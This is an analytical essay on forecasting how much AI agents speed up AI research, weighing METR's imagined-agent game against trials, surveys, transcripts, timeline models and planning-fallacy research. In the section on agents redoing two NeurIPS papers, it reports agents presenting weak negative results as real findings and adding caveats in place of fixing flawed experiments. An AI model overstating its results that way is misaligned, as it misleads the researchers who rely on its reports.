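L is the amount of human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the uplift is 1 / (1 − f). If AI does half the tasks, for example, the same people can put twice as much effort into each of the others, and the uplift is 2. Kwa guessed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which means an uplift of 1.33 to 2 over having no AI.

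The players' rating could be used to set f. Multiplying an uplift of 3 to 5 by the baseline uplift of 1.33 to 2 gives an uplift of 4 to 10 over no AI, which would mean that AI had automated 75% to 90% of the work. This assumes that people at AI companies would gain as much as METR's staff, which the game did not test.

The exponent α determines how much faster the research goes. Kwa's ranges imply an α of about 0.10 to 0.35, close to the 0.10 to 0.44 from Forethought's interviews. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because both exponents apply to labour, though Forethought's figures average over years of progress. With Kwa's values, an uplift of 3 for the staff raises research output by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5, and an uplift of 5 raises it by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. A forecaster who used the players' ratings directly as the speed of AI progress would therefore greatly overstate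 the speedup.

The rating would also be relevant to how quickly automation spreads as AI improves. Kwa measures improvement in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and estimates its growth at about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026. One input to the model is how much effective compute must grow to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. Kwa gives a wide range for this, from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold.

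Suppose the tools of February 2026 gave an uplift of 2 over no AI, and 200-hour agents arrive 12 to 18 months later, as METR expected. At a growth rate of 13-fold a year, the required growth would be about 5-fold to 11-fold if those agents gave an uplift of 3, and about 3-fold to 6-fold if they gave an uplift of 5. Taken at face value, the players' ratings point to the fast end of Kwa's range or beyond it. This is one of the two parameters that most affect when the model reaches 99% automation.

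Kwa's model appeared too early to use the game in this way. It also has no speedup exponent, because Kwa deliberately left out time horizons. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter describing whether horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the date at which AI automates coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspected that time horizon was too poorly defined to pin that parameter down and preferred rough estimates of uplift. One suggestion was to ask employees of AI companies about their current uplift, which they have at least experienced.

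The AI Futures Project has moved in the same direction. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their favourite method now extrapolates coding uplift. The simplest version assumes uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, which keeps uplift above 1, the speed of working without AI. Kwa's model makes nearly the same assumption, since its uplift minus 1 equals f / (1 − f), which grows as a power of effective compute.

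Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. At that rate, uplift minus 1 would take 4.2 doublings to rise from 1 to 19, which it would reach in May 2028. Needing an uplift of 32 instead of 20 would add only three and a half months.

Kokotajlo's figures also allow a rough check on the game. They imply a coding uplift of about 1.4 in February 2026, 3.3 in February 2027 and 6.3 in August 2027. By the time METR expected 200-hour agents, coding would be 2.3 to 4.4 times as fast as when the players made their estimates, which overlaps with the players' range of 3 to 5. But the players were rating all their work, including the parts that agents speed up less than coding, so their view was probably a little more optimistic than Kokotajlo's.

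### What forecasters used instead

In July, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill published a note (METR, 2026) about *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that models how AI could speed up its own development. They identify the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the model. The game was about part of that relationship, and Cunningham had been one of its three players, but the note doesn't mention the game. Cunningham and Whitfill call the paper's numerical estimates "very loose" and ask AI companies to release more data.

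In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied most on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. It would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it thought perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

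They stressed that making all progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Even with α at 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, Kwa's formula implies that employees would need to be about 4.6 times as productive to raise research output by a factor of 1.7 if computing power stayed the same.

The new estimate changed the forecast a lot. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched this estimate, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Adding an estimate of 1.2 for May made the date later, because it implied slower growth than most of those runs had. Extrapolating from employees' own reports of uplift, without the model, gave a date of mid-2028. None of these methods uses the players' ratings.

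The Anthropic assessment was the sensible one to prefer because it concerned an actual AI company and present-day tools, but it wasn't a precise measurement. METR disclosed that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Kwa had proposed the AI-research version of the game to inform such models, but as of mid-November 2026, METR's list of notes included no write-up of a second game. An AI-research version could still show that a company is about to run into a new bottleneck, which an extrapolation from current uplift won't.

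### Forecasting from a hypothetical test result

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the probability of faster AI progress, rather than to imagine working with an agent. They asked first with no conditions, and then assuming that AI had achieved particular results in evaluations.

The participants were eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI, but only one had a doctorate in computer science, so they weren't typical AI researchers.

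The main question was whether effective compute would grow in some two-year period before 2029 by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold acceleration. The survey measured growth between an older model and a newer one by how much more computing power the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer model, if a team had about three months to adapt them. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown by a factor of four. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge when two models were equally good, based largely on their economic value.

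| Median probability of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The 18% chance quoted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is thus the superforecasters' median. The hypothetical result multiplied the superforecasters' odds by about 2.5 and left the experts' odds nearly unchanged, which brought the groups much closer together. The experts may already have expected AI to get that far, or they may have doubted that this would be enough to speed up progress.

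Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, would have changed neither group's forecasts much, since many participants already expected AI to achieve them by 2027. One participant also thought the benchmark left out much of the novelty and open-ended planning that AI research needs. The forecasts would have changed much more if a panel of experts had judged that AI could replace human researchers. The forecasting experts thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained far more sceptical.

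The groups were even further apart on what would happen to society. The survey covered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption in a single year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even under the assumption of a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that and doubted that AGI would have such drastic effects.

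These medians are also fragile. On several questions, individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the central concepts differently despite the careful definitions. But unlike a single rating, this format lets participants say that an acceleration is possible but unlikely, and lets others check later whether it happened.

The pilot's threefold acceleration is also much harder to reach than an uplift of 3 for METR's players. If Kwa's α is 0.35, staff would need an uplift of about 23 to triple research output without more computing power. Someone could therefore accept every rating from the game and still agree with the superforecasters' estimate of 8%.

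## How imagined speedups compare with measured ones

No public model has a 200-hour time horizon yet, so nobody can check METR's three-to-five figure directly. Researchers can more easily check whether people can tell how much an AI they have just used sped them up.

METR compared expected and measured speedups in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers brought 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still thought AI had cut the time by about 20%.

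The slowdown measured with early-2025 tools is long out of date, as are the tools. The developers' error still matters because their speedup was easier to estimate than that of the players in METR's game, who had to imagine both the work and the tool. The developers believed that tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, when they took 119% as long, so they overestimated their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the players made an error of the same size, their estimated speedup of three to five times would shrink to between two and three and a half. But there is no strong reason to expect the same factor, because the players were judging a much more capable agent and, as METR staff, presumably knew about the trial.

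### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) gave these results:

| Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
| 10 of them, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
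| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

METR doesn't trust the two newer estimates. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Those tasks would have shown a tenfold speedup, so leaving them out lowers the estimate.

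Agents also made time harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw results, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much larger. It listed several other ways to measure uplift, including surveys, records of people's work with agents, and experiments in which everyone does the same task.

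### What users report

Around the time of the game, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI tools they were using. The median respondent reported a 3x increase in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR expected a gap like this. A researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but it may hardly matter to the project.

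METR had several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. It had designed two of the value questions so that their answers should roughly match, and they didn't. It also examined the seven people who had given at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. METR could see the finished work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others and had too little information on another two. Only the seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought that person had gained more in quantity than in value. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

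METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about the 2025 trial and adjust their answers for it, which would make those answers more accurate. The staff may instead adjust too far, or do work that AI helps less. If the first explanation is right, METR was a better place than most to run the game.

The survey's median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The forecast rise from 2 to 2.5 is a further uplift of 1.25 times, while METR's players expected a further uplift of three to five times from agents that METR thought would arrive between February and August 2027.

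That gap is partly because the respondents were forecasting value, while the players' rating fits total output best. Many respondents also probably didn't expect 200-hour agents by March 2027, whereas the players had to assume them. Spending two hours with a detailed description of a powerful agent may also make people expect more from it. METR would like to repeat the survey with the same people, which would at least show whether their forecasts for 2027 were too low.

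### What the transcripts add

Transcripts of coding-agent sessions avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. Amy Deng, a METR researcher, collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the same successful work unaided. Deng divided this estimate by the time the staff spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed something. The staff's time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times (METR, 2026).

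Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift. One reason is that people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member checked eight pieces of work and found that about three and a half were of this kind, making up 47% of the estimated time. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours of work in 8, an uplift of 2.5. The judge also tended to overestimate savings. When several staff estimated their own savings for a few days, every estimate was below the judge's.

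The range shows a problem with the game's baseline. The person with the largest savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the other six ran between 1.05 and 1.52. Suppose the imaginary agent would make two colleagues 12 times as fast as they would be with no AI. If current AI already makes one of them twice as fast and the other four times as fast, the first should report an uplift of 6 and the second 3, even though they agree about the agent. Differences like this could explain some of the spread in the players' ratings.

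### The closest test of the game

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, measures almost the same thing as the players' rating. Every participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. The runs with Fable 5 reached the eight-hour performance of Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast.

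This design avoids the worst problems of the earlier trial. Every participant has an AI, so nobody has to refuse to take part, and METR chooses the task, so participants can't hold any back. The comparison also suits the game unusually well because the players' baseline was the tools of February 2026, the best of which was Opus 4.6.

METR had previously measured AIs working alone on optimisation. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR had drawn a hypothetical curve for people and AI working together, which in theory should beat either alone. METR cautioned that in some of its earlier work, people working with AI had done worse than people working alone. The pilot replaces part of the hypothetical curve with a measurement.

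To compare the pilot with the game, you need the ratio R between the two models' time horizons. The speedup exponent is then

b = ln 1.8 / ln R

| Fable 5's horizon relative to Opus 4.6's | Speedup exponent | Uplift this implies for a 200-hour agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 0.85 | 11 |
| 3 times | 0.54 | 4.5 |
| 4.5 times | 0.39 | 3 |
| 8 times | 0.28 | 2.2 |

The pilot would match the game's exponent of 0.39 if Fable 5's horizon were 4.5 times as long as that of Opus 4.6, or about 54 hours, well above the 16 hours beyond which METR called its measurements unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of the same class, is a rough stand-in for Fable 5. METR put its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, compared with a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, so the ratio is between 2.5 and 3. That gives an exponent of 0.54 to 0.64, at or above the top of the range from the players'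 ratings.

If Fable 5 is better than Mythos Preview, the ratio is larger and the exponent smaller. The ratio could also differ at 50% success. Errors in METR's human times matter less, because they mostly cancel out of the ratio. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if one model's horizon rose by 28% and the other's by 47%, the exponent would change by only about 0.1.

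So the pilot doesn't suggest that the players were too optimistic, at least about this kind of work. Making a script run faster is close to the best case for an agent, because anyone can time the script. It is also the kind of job Kwa thought an agent could be left to do overnight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they are significantly weaker on tasks that need strategic judgement.

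The participants also had no reviewers to wait for. In Kwa's six-week paper, the researcher's own steps take 6 of the 42 days. Doing them 1.8 times as fast would save less than three days and bring the paper out only 7% faster.

The figure of 1.8 also depends on the target used for the comparison. People who optimise a script usually make quick gains at first and slower ones later. If the Opus 4.6 users had made nearly all their progress in the first five hours, Fable 5 would have a much smaller lead in reaching that slightly lower target. For a target that the Opus 4.6 users never reached, the speedup would have no finite value. A project usually has to be good enough by some date, and its target may fall among the early, quick gains or the later, slow ones.

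### Losing a better model

A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, which allowed a comparison on ordinary work. Developers who had been using it in Claude Code went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8, until 1 July, and Yining Hua of Harvard studied the effect on their output. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary, the rate at which they got code merged barely changed. Five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable increase, while adopting a coding agent in the first place had made a much larger difference.

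This is consistent with the pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the developers lost less than the gap METR measured. Two and a half weeks is also a short time, and somebody still has to review each change before merging it. A count of merged changes can't show whether the changes became smaller or less useful. But the result is what you'd expect if a better model speeds up the part of the work that was already fast.

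### Evidence from whole companies

Kwa's July note, which inferred an uplift of more than 2 from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else. In Kwa's formula, the researcher's uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time spent coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Suppose a researcher used to code half the time and now produces eight times as much code. The uplift is then 2.7 if σ is 0.5, 2.8 if σ is 1, and 2.9 if σ is 2, so σ hardly matters in this range. The share of time spent coding matters much more. When σ is 1, the uplift is 8^β, which is 2 for someone who used to code a third of the time and 1.5 for someone who used to code a fifth of the time.

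These figures compare 2026 with 2021–2024, so unlike the players' ratings, they include the gains from the tools of February 2026.

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR examined how quickly the company's models were improving, which is closer to what forecasters need. METR studied performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. As Lorica summarises it, METR estimated that the pace had doubled on well-defined tasks, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It also thought that AI probably contributed less to the acceleration in late 2025 than other factors did.

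That estimate is hard to reconcile with the forecast of Forethought's most cautious interviewee, who expected 900 times as much thinking to make progress only 1.5 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI had already made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast by October 2026, with far less extra labour. Either the interviewee was much too pessimistic, or progress on benchmarks of well-defined tasks has sped up more than AI progress as a whole. If the lower end of METR's range is correct, the interviewee could still be right.

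### Two research papers redone by agents

The best evidence on whole projects comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, before either paper was public. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access to write its own paper. The researchers who had spent months on the original then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

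Both papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the original researchers. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that.

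The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The AI reviewers never accepted a paper in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The agents finished early with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Both papers broke the conference's formatting rules. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, they saw nearly all the same failures.

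These results fit Kwa's imagined timeline, in which the agent writes the code and a researcher designs the study and reads the results. They give anyone replaying a finished project reason to doubt that the agent could have taken over the design too. They don't show how much faster a researcher would have been with the agent's help. Someone who checked on the agent the first evening could have told it, perhaps in a few minutes, to use better data or to keep the ambitious aim.

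Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues planned to run more papers with newer models, including Fable 5.

### Predicting an uplift trial in biology

Forecasters have also tried to predict the uplift from AI before anyone knew the result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, and the others also had language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

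| | Internet only | With AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The actual success rates amount to about five people succeeding with only the internet and four with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial can't rule out that AI helped somewhat.

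Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least, though they caution that the groups were small. That ranking holds for success rates, but the virologists come closest on uplift (the median forecast for novices with AI divided by the median for novices without it) because they were too optimistic about both groups of novices. Predicting how well people will do with AI is evidently a different skill from predicting how much the AI helps them.

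The median forecast was about 1.8 times too high for novices without AI and 5 times too high for novices with it, so the implied uplift was almost three times too high. METR's players also had to guess both numbers in their ratio. Forecasters have usually underestimated AI on benchmarks, and Parry and colleagues note that its scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected. But the same kind of people overestimated how well novices would do with AI in a laboratory.

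## Known errors in imagined futures and the design choices that reduce them

Psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at predicting how long their own work will take, and have tested a few ways to improve these predictions. The table pairs some likely errors in a project simulation with changes that might reduce them. Kwa mentions none of these changes when describing METR's game.

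| Likely error | Change to the exercise | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans leave out delays | Compare with records of similar projects | Experiments with students' assignments |
| Imagining success makes it seem likelier | Also play a failure, and rate before and after | Only proposed; experiments support parts of it |
| Players influence each other's ratings | Rate privately, discuss, then rate again | Expert forecasting; replay studies used only separate answers |
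| One gamemaster affects every rating | Run several tables with different gamemasters | Only proposed; role-play experiments used many separate groups |
| The game itself may inflate output | Play it with current AI, then do the real work | Only proposed |

### Plans that leave out delays

People tend to expect their own project to go as planned, even when they know similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in theses that were nearly finished. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, and only 30% finished by the date they had given. When they had to assume that everything would go as poorly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days, still about a week less than they took. The averages leave out four students who hadn't finished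 two semesters later.

In a second study, students were 74% sure on average that they would finish a school project by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. Students who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest, so METR probably couldn't fix its ratings just by promising to score them. *Backward planning*, a later paper, cites studies that found the same optimism in personal and work-related tasks as well as academic ones.

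In a third study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about past problems. METR's spreadsheet encourages the same kind of thinking, because players enter what they and their agents will do in each hour. A player is unlikely to enter an hour lost to a broken server or a colleague's urgent question, and the game is too short for mistakes that surface late to cause rework.

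For example, a player might spend all seven hours of a simulated day on the project. On a real day, two of those hours might go to unrelated messages and meetings, and another to redoing work from the day before, leaving four hours of useful work. If the player's idea of a normal week already allows for such losses, an apparent uplift of 4 would really be about 2.3.

Some older laboratory experiments, which Buehler and colleagues summarise, resemble METR's game even more closely. People planned a series of errands in an imaginary town and typically overestimated how much they could do in the time available, and they kept doing so even after repeated feedback that they had planned too much.

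An uplift is a ratio, so some of the optimism may cancel out. If a player expects a job to take one day with the agent and five without it, but it would really take two and ten, the estimated uplift of five is still right. But METR's players only played the version with the agent. They planned that work hour by hour, and probably judged the time without the agent from a general sense of how long such work takes. If they were as optimistic as the thesis students about the work with the agent, and accurate about the work without it, their uplift ratings of 3 to 5 would fall to between 1.8 and 3. METR's 2025 developer trial suggests a similar correction. However, students may finish late simply because they put off starting, which matters less in a two-day sprint.

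Looking at how long similar projects took can make forecasts more accurate, but a reminder isn't enough. In their fourth study, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks.

| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
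| Recalled similar assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Students worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, then described a plausible way that could happen. This removed the optimism from their predictions overall, but individual predictions were no more accurate, because some students now allowed too much time. A forecaster who averages many ratings would still benefit, since errors in opposite directions cancel, but with only three players, much of the error could remain.

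METR could ask its players to list a few finished projects with their planned and actual dates, then describe how the simulated project might run as late as those did. For steps the agent can't shorten, such as an AI company's review, METR could use past durations instead of the players' guesses. Players might also raise a rating if the records show that work without the agent takes longer than they remember. There are no records for a 200-hour agent, but METR could look at how much each earlier generation of tools helped compared with what its staff had expected.

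It may also help to ask someone who isn't doing the work. In the fifth study, other students predicted when participants from the fourth would finish. These observers were about four times as likely as the participants to mention possible problems, but their predictions were too long. They predicted 8.5 days on average, while the participants predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The midpoint of the two predictions, 7.0 days, is close to the actual time, but that may be luck, because the participants finished this assignment earlier than they said they usually did. Still, a colleague who hadn't played could read METR's spreadsheet and give a separate rating, and a large gap between that rating and the players' would be worth discussing.

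### Success that becomes easier to picture

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record. Carroll proposed that people judge an event to be more likely when they can picture it more easily.

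Two hours of picturing a powerful agent could therefore make players more confident that such agents will arrive soon and will help a lot. Carroll's football result suggests some caution about the second effect, because an uplift rating is a number, more like a team's season record than a yes-or-no question about a bowl game, and imagining a season had no visible effect on the record people predicted. The experiments give more reason to distrust players who leave the game certain that 200-hour agents are coming than to reduce the three-to-five figure by any particular amount.

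The way people describe an outcome can also change how likely it seems. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out a theory of this in *Support Theory* (1994). In the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of A, when the only alternative is B, is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support, or strength of evidence, that a description brings to mind. Listing the particular ways an outcome could happen usually increases its support. Say that "the project finishes on time" has a support of 3 and "it finishes late" has a support of 1, so a player puts the chance of finishing on time at 75%. The gamemaster then replaces "late" with "late because of a slow reviewer, a failed training run or a hidden mistake", and its support rises to 2. The player's estimate falls to 60%, although nobody has learned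 anything new.

The theory applies less neatly to the players' hourly plans. It concerns lists of alternatives, any one of which would produce the outcome, whereas every step in a plan may have to succeed. If eight steps each have an independent 90% chance of going well, the whole plan has a 43% chance. Adding detail to a plan can make success feel more likely while adding more ways to fail. The theory applies most clearly to possible delays, and listing them can offset the attention the game gives to progress.

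METR could test whether imagining an outcome changes players' ratings of the agent by adding a short failure version of the game. Players would rate the agent before and after the game. The gamemaster would then announce that the work had gone only 1.2 times as fast as before, and the players would spend ten minutes filling in the spreadsheet to explain why, then rate the agent a third time. Some groups would play the failure version first, to show whether the order matters. If ratings rise after the successful version and fall after the failure, at least part of the change probably comes from the story the players have just imagined.

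The gamemaster should choose the disappointing result, because the thesis students' own worst case was too mild. There is also some indirect evidence that a failure version would help. Buehler and colleagues couldn't rule out that their remedy worked because students wrote a more pessimistic story, rather than because they thought about the past. But Carroll's students each imagined only one outcome, so Carroll's experiments don't show that imagining both would cancel the effect.

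Players should give their first rating before they see anyone else's number, including METR's three to five. Otherwise they may anchor on it, as the biomedical researchers may have anchored on the speedups in their survey. Tversky and Koehler's results also suggest asking players how many of 20 similar projects would finish in time, because adding detail distorts judgements of frequency less than judgements of probability.

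### When acting things out helps

The case for playing a game comes mostly from research on conflicts. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company that wanted to know how a new wholesale market would behave. Its executives played the managers of the competing generating companies. Their actions in the game differed so much from what they believed would happen that they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later said that the role-play had predicted the future correctly.

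Green tested the idea with real disputes, such as a nurses' strike over pay. Students received a description of a dispute and a role, met in groups, and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Each group's decision counted as a forecast of what the real parties had done. Other students read about the dispute and picked the most likely decision from a list, and 21 game theorists did the same. The role-play forecasts came from 933 participants in 158 groups.

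Green (2005) replaced one of the original six disputes and added two more in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. *Role Thinking* covers nine disputes and tests whether imagining yourself in each party's position is enough. The table gives the share of forecasts that matched the real decision.

| Disputes | Guessing at random | Judgement without acting | Game theorists | Role-play in groups |
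|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six (2002) | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |
| Eight (2005) | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |
| Nine (*Role Thinking*) | 28% | 31–33%, after thinking about each role | Not tested | 60% |

Thinking about the roles was barely more accurate than guessing, even among naval postgraduate students whom the study treated as experts. The benefit seems to come from interaction between players, which favours METR's three-person game over Kwa's earlier one-player trials, at least for learning how colleagues would respond to each other.

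The experiments have several weaknesses. They used few disputes, many of which appeared in more than one study, and participants chose from lists of about three to six possible decisions. Only 21 of the 558 game theorists Green first contacted supplied forecasts, and they were not paid. Other researchers suggested that the disputes might not suit game theory, so Green added three of the kinds that game theorists prefer. The game theorists were right 39% of the time on these, compared with 63% for the role-players.

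Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that the biases in Green's design favoured the game theorists, so the true advantage of role-play was probably larger than measured. But Armstrong is a leading advocate of role-play and had supplied the role-play results for four of the original six disputes. Independent replications would be more convincing than another analysis of the same cases.

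One of Green's six original disputes resembles a project team more than the others do, because the players were all directors of the same drug company, with a common purpose, deciding what to do about one of its drugs. Role-play matched the real decision 76% of the time, compared with 34% for unaided judgement. Game theorists did better still, at 84%, but this was the only dispute in which they beat the role-players. Role-play may therefore still help when everyone is on the same side, though a single case is weak evidence.

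Even if it does, predicting a decision is different from predicting how fast work will go. Students can reproduce the anger, bargaining and compromises of a pay dispute because they respond to each other much as the real parties did. METR's players can't reproduce an agent that doesn't exist or discover how often its code would fail, so the gamemaster has to supply those facts. A role-play can also predict a decision correctly even if the negotiation takes one hour instead of three weeks, but a forecast of uplift will be wrong if it gets the durations wrong.

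Role-play should be more useful for the parts of a project that depend on people's choices. In Kwa's imagined six-week paper, an AI company takes 14 days to review METR's findings. METR wants to publish quickly, while the company may want more time or different wording. Two groups with separate instructions could play METR and the company and negotiate over a draft. The outcome might show whether the company would accept a shorter review. METR's records would be a better source for estimating how long the review would take.

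### Ratings that aren't independent

The three players in METR's game were colleagues. Kwa wrote the scenario, ruled on the agent's work, reported the ratings and hoped to make the game a regular event. This doesn't mean that anyone exaggerated, but the ratings shared several influences. Kwa also doesn't say whether the players wrote down their ratings before discussing them. If a senior colleague says "about four" first, someone who was thinking of two may say three. Buehler and colleagues note that groups often reach more extreme judgements than individuals do.

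The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed during the Cold War, deals with this by keeping experts apart. Each expert answers, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over one or more further rounds. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") also starts with private estimates but then lets people discuss them. Each person then makes another private estimate, and the coordinator combines these second estimates mathematically, so nobody has to agree. For a quantity, people give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value.

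IDEA would fit easily into METR's 35-minute debrief. Players could spend five minutes writing their first estimates, 20 minutes discussing the differences and five minutes revising. METR should then publish both sets. A forecaster would learn much more from ratings of 2, 3 and 5 than from the statement that most players said three to five. If the ratings changed to 4, 4 and 4 after the discussion, that would be a warning that players may have conformed to the group. Writing the answers first prevents copying, although with only three players, everyone can probably guess who gave which answer.

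Private ratings can't remove an influence that all the players share, such as a lenient gamemaster. Adding players to the same table doesn't help much either. If G is the typical variation between gamemasters and P the typical variation between players with the same gamemaster, both on a logarithmic scale, the error in the average rating is roughly

√(G²/g + P²/n)

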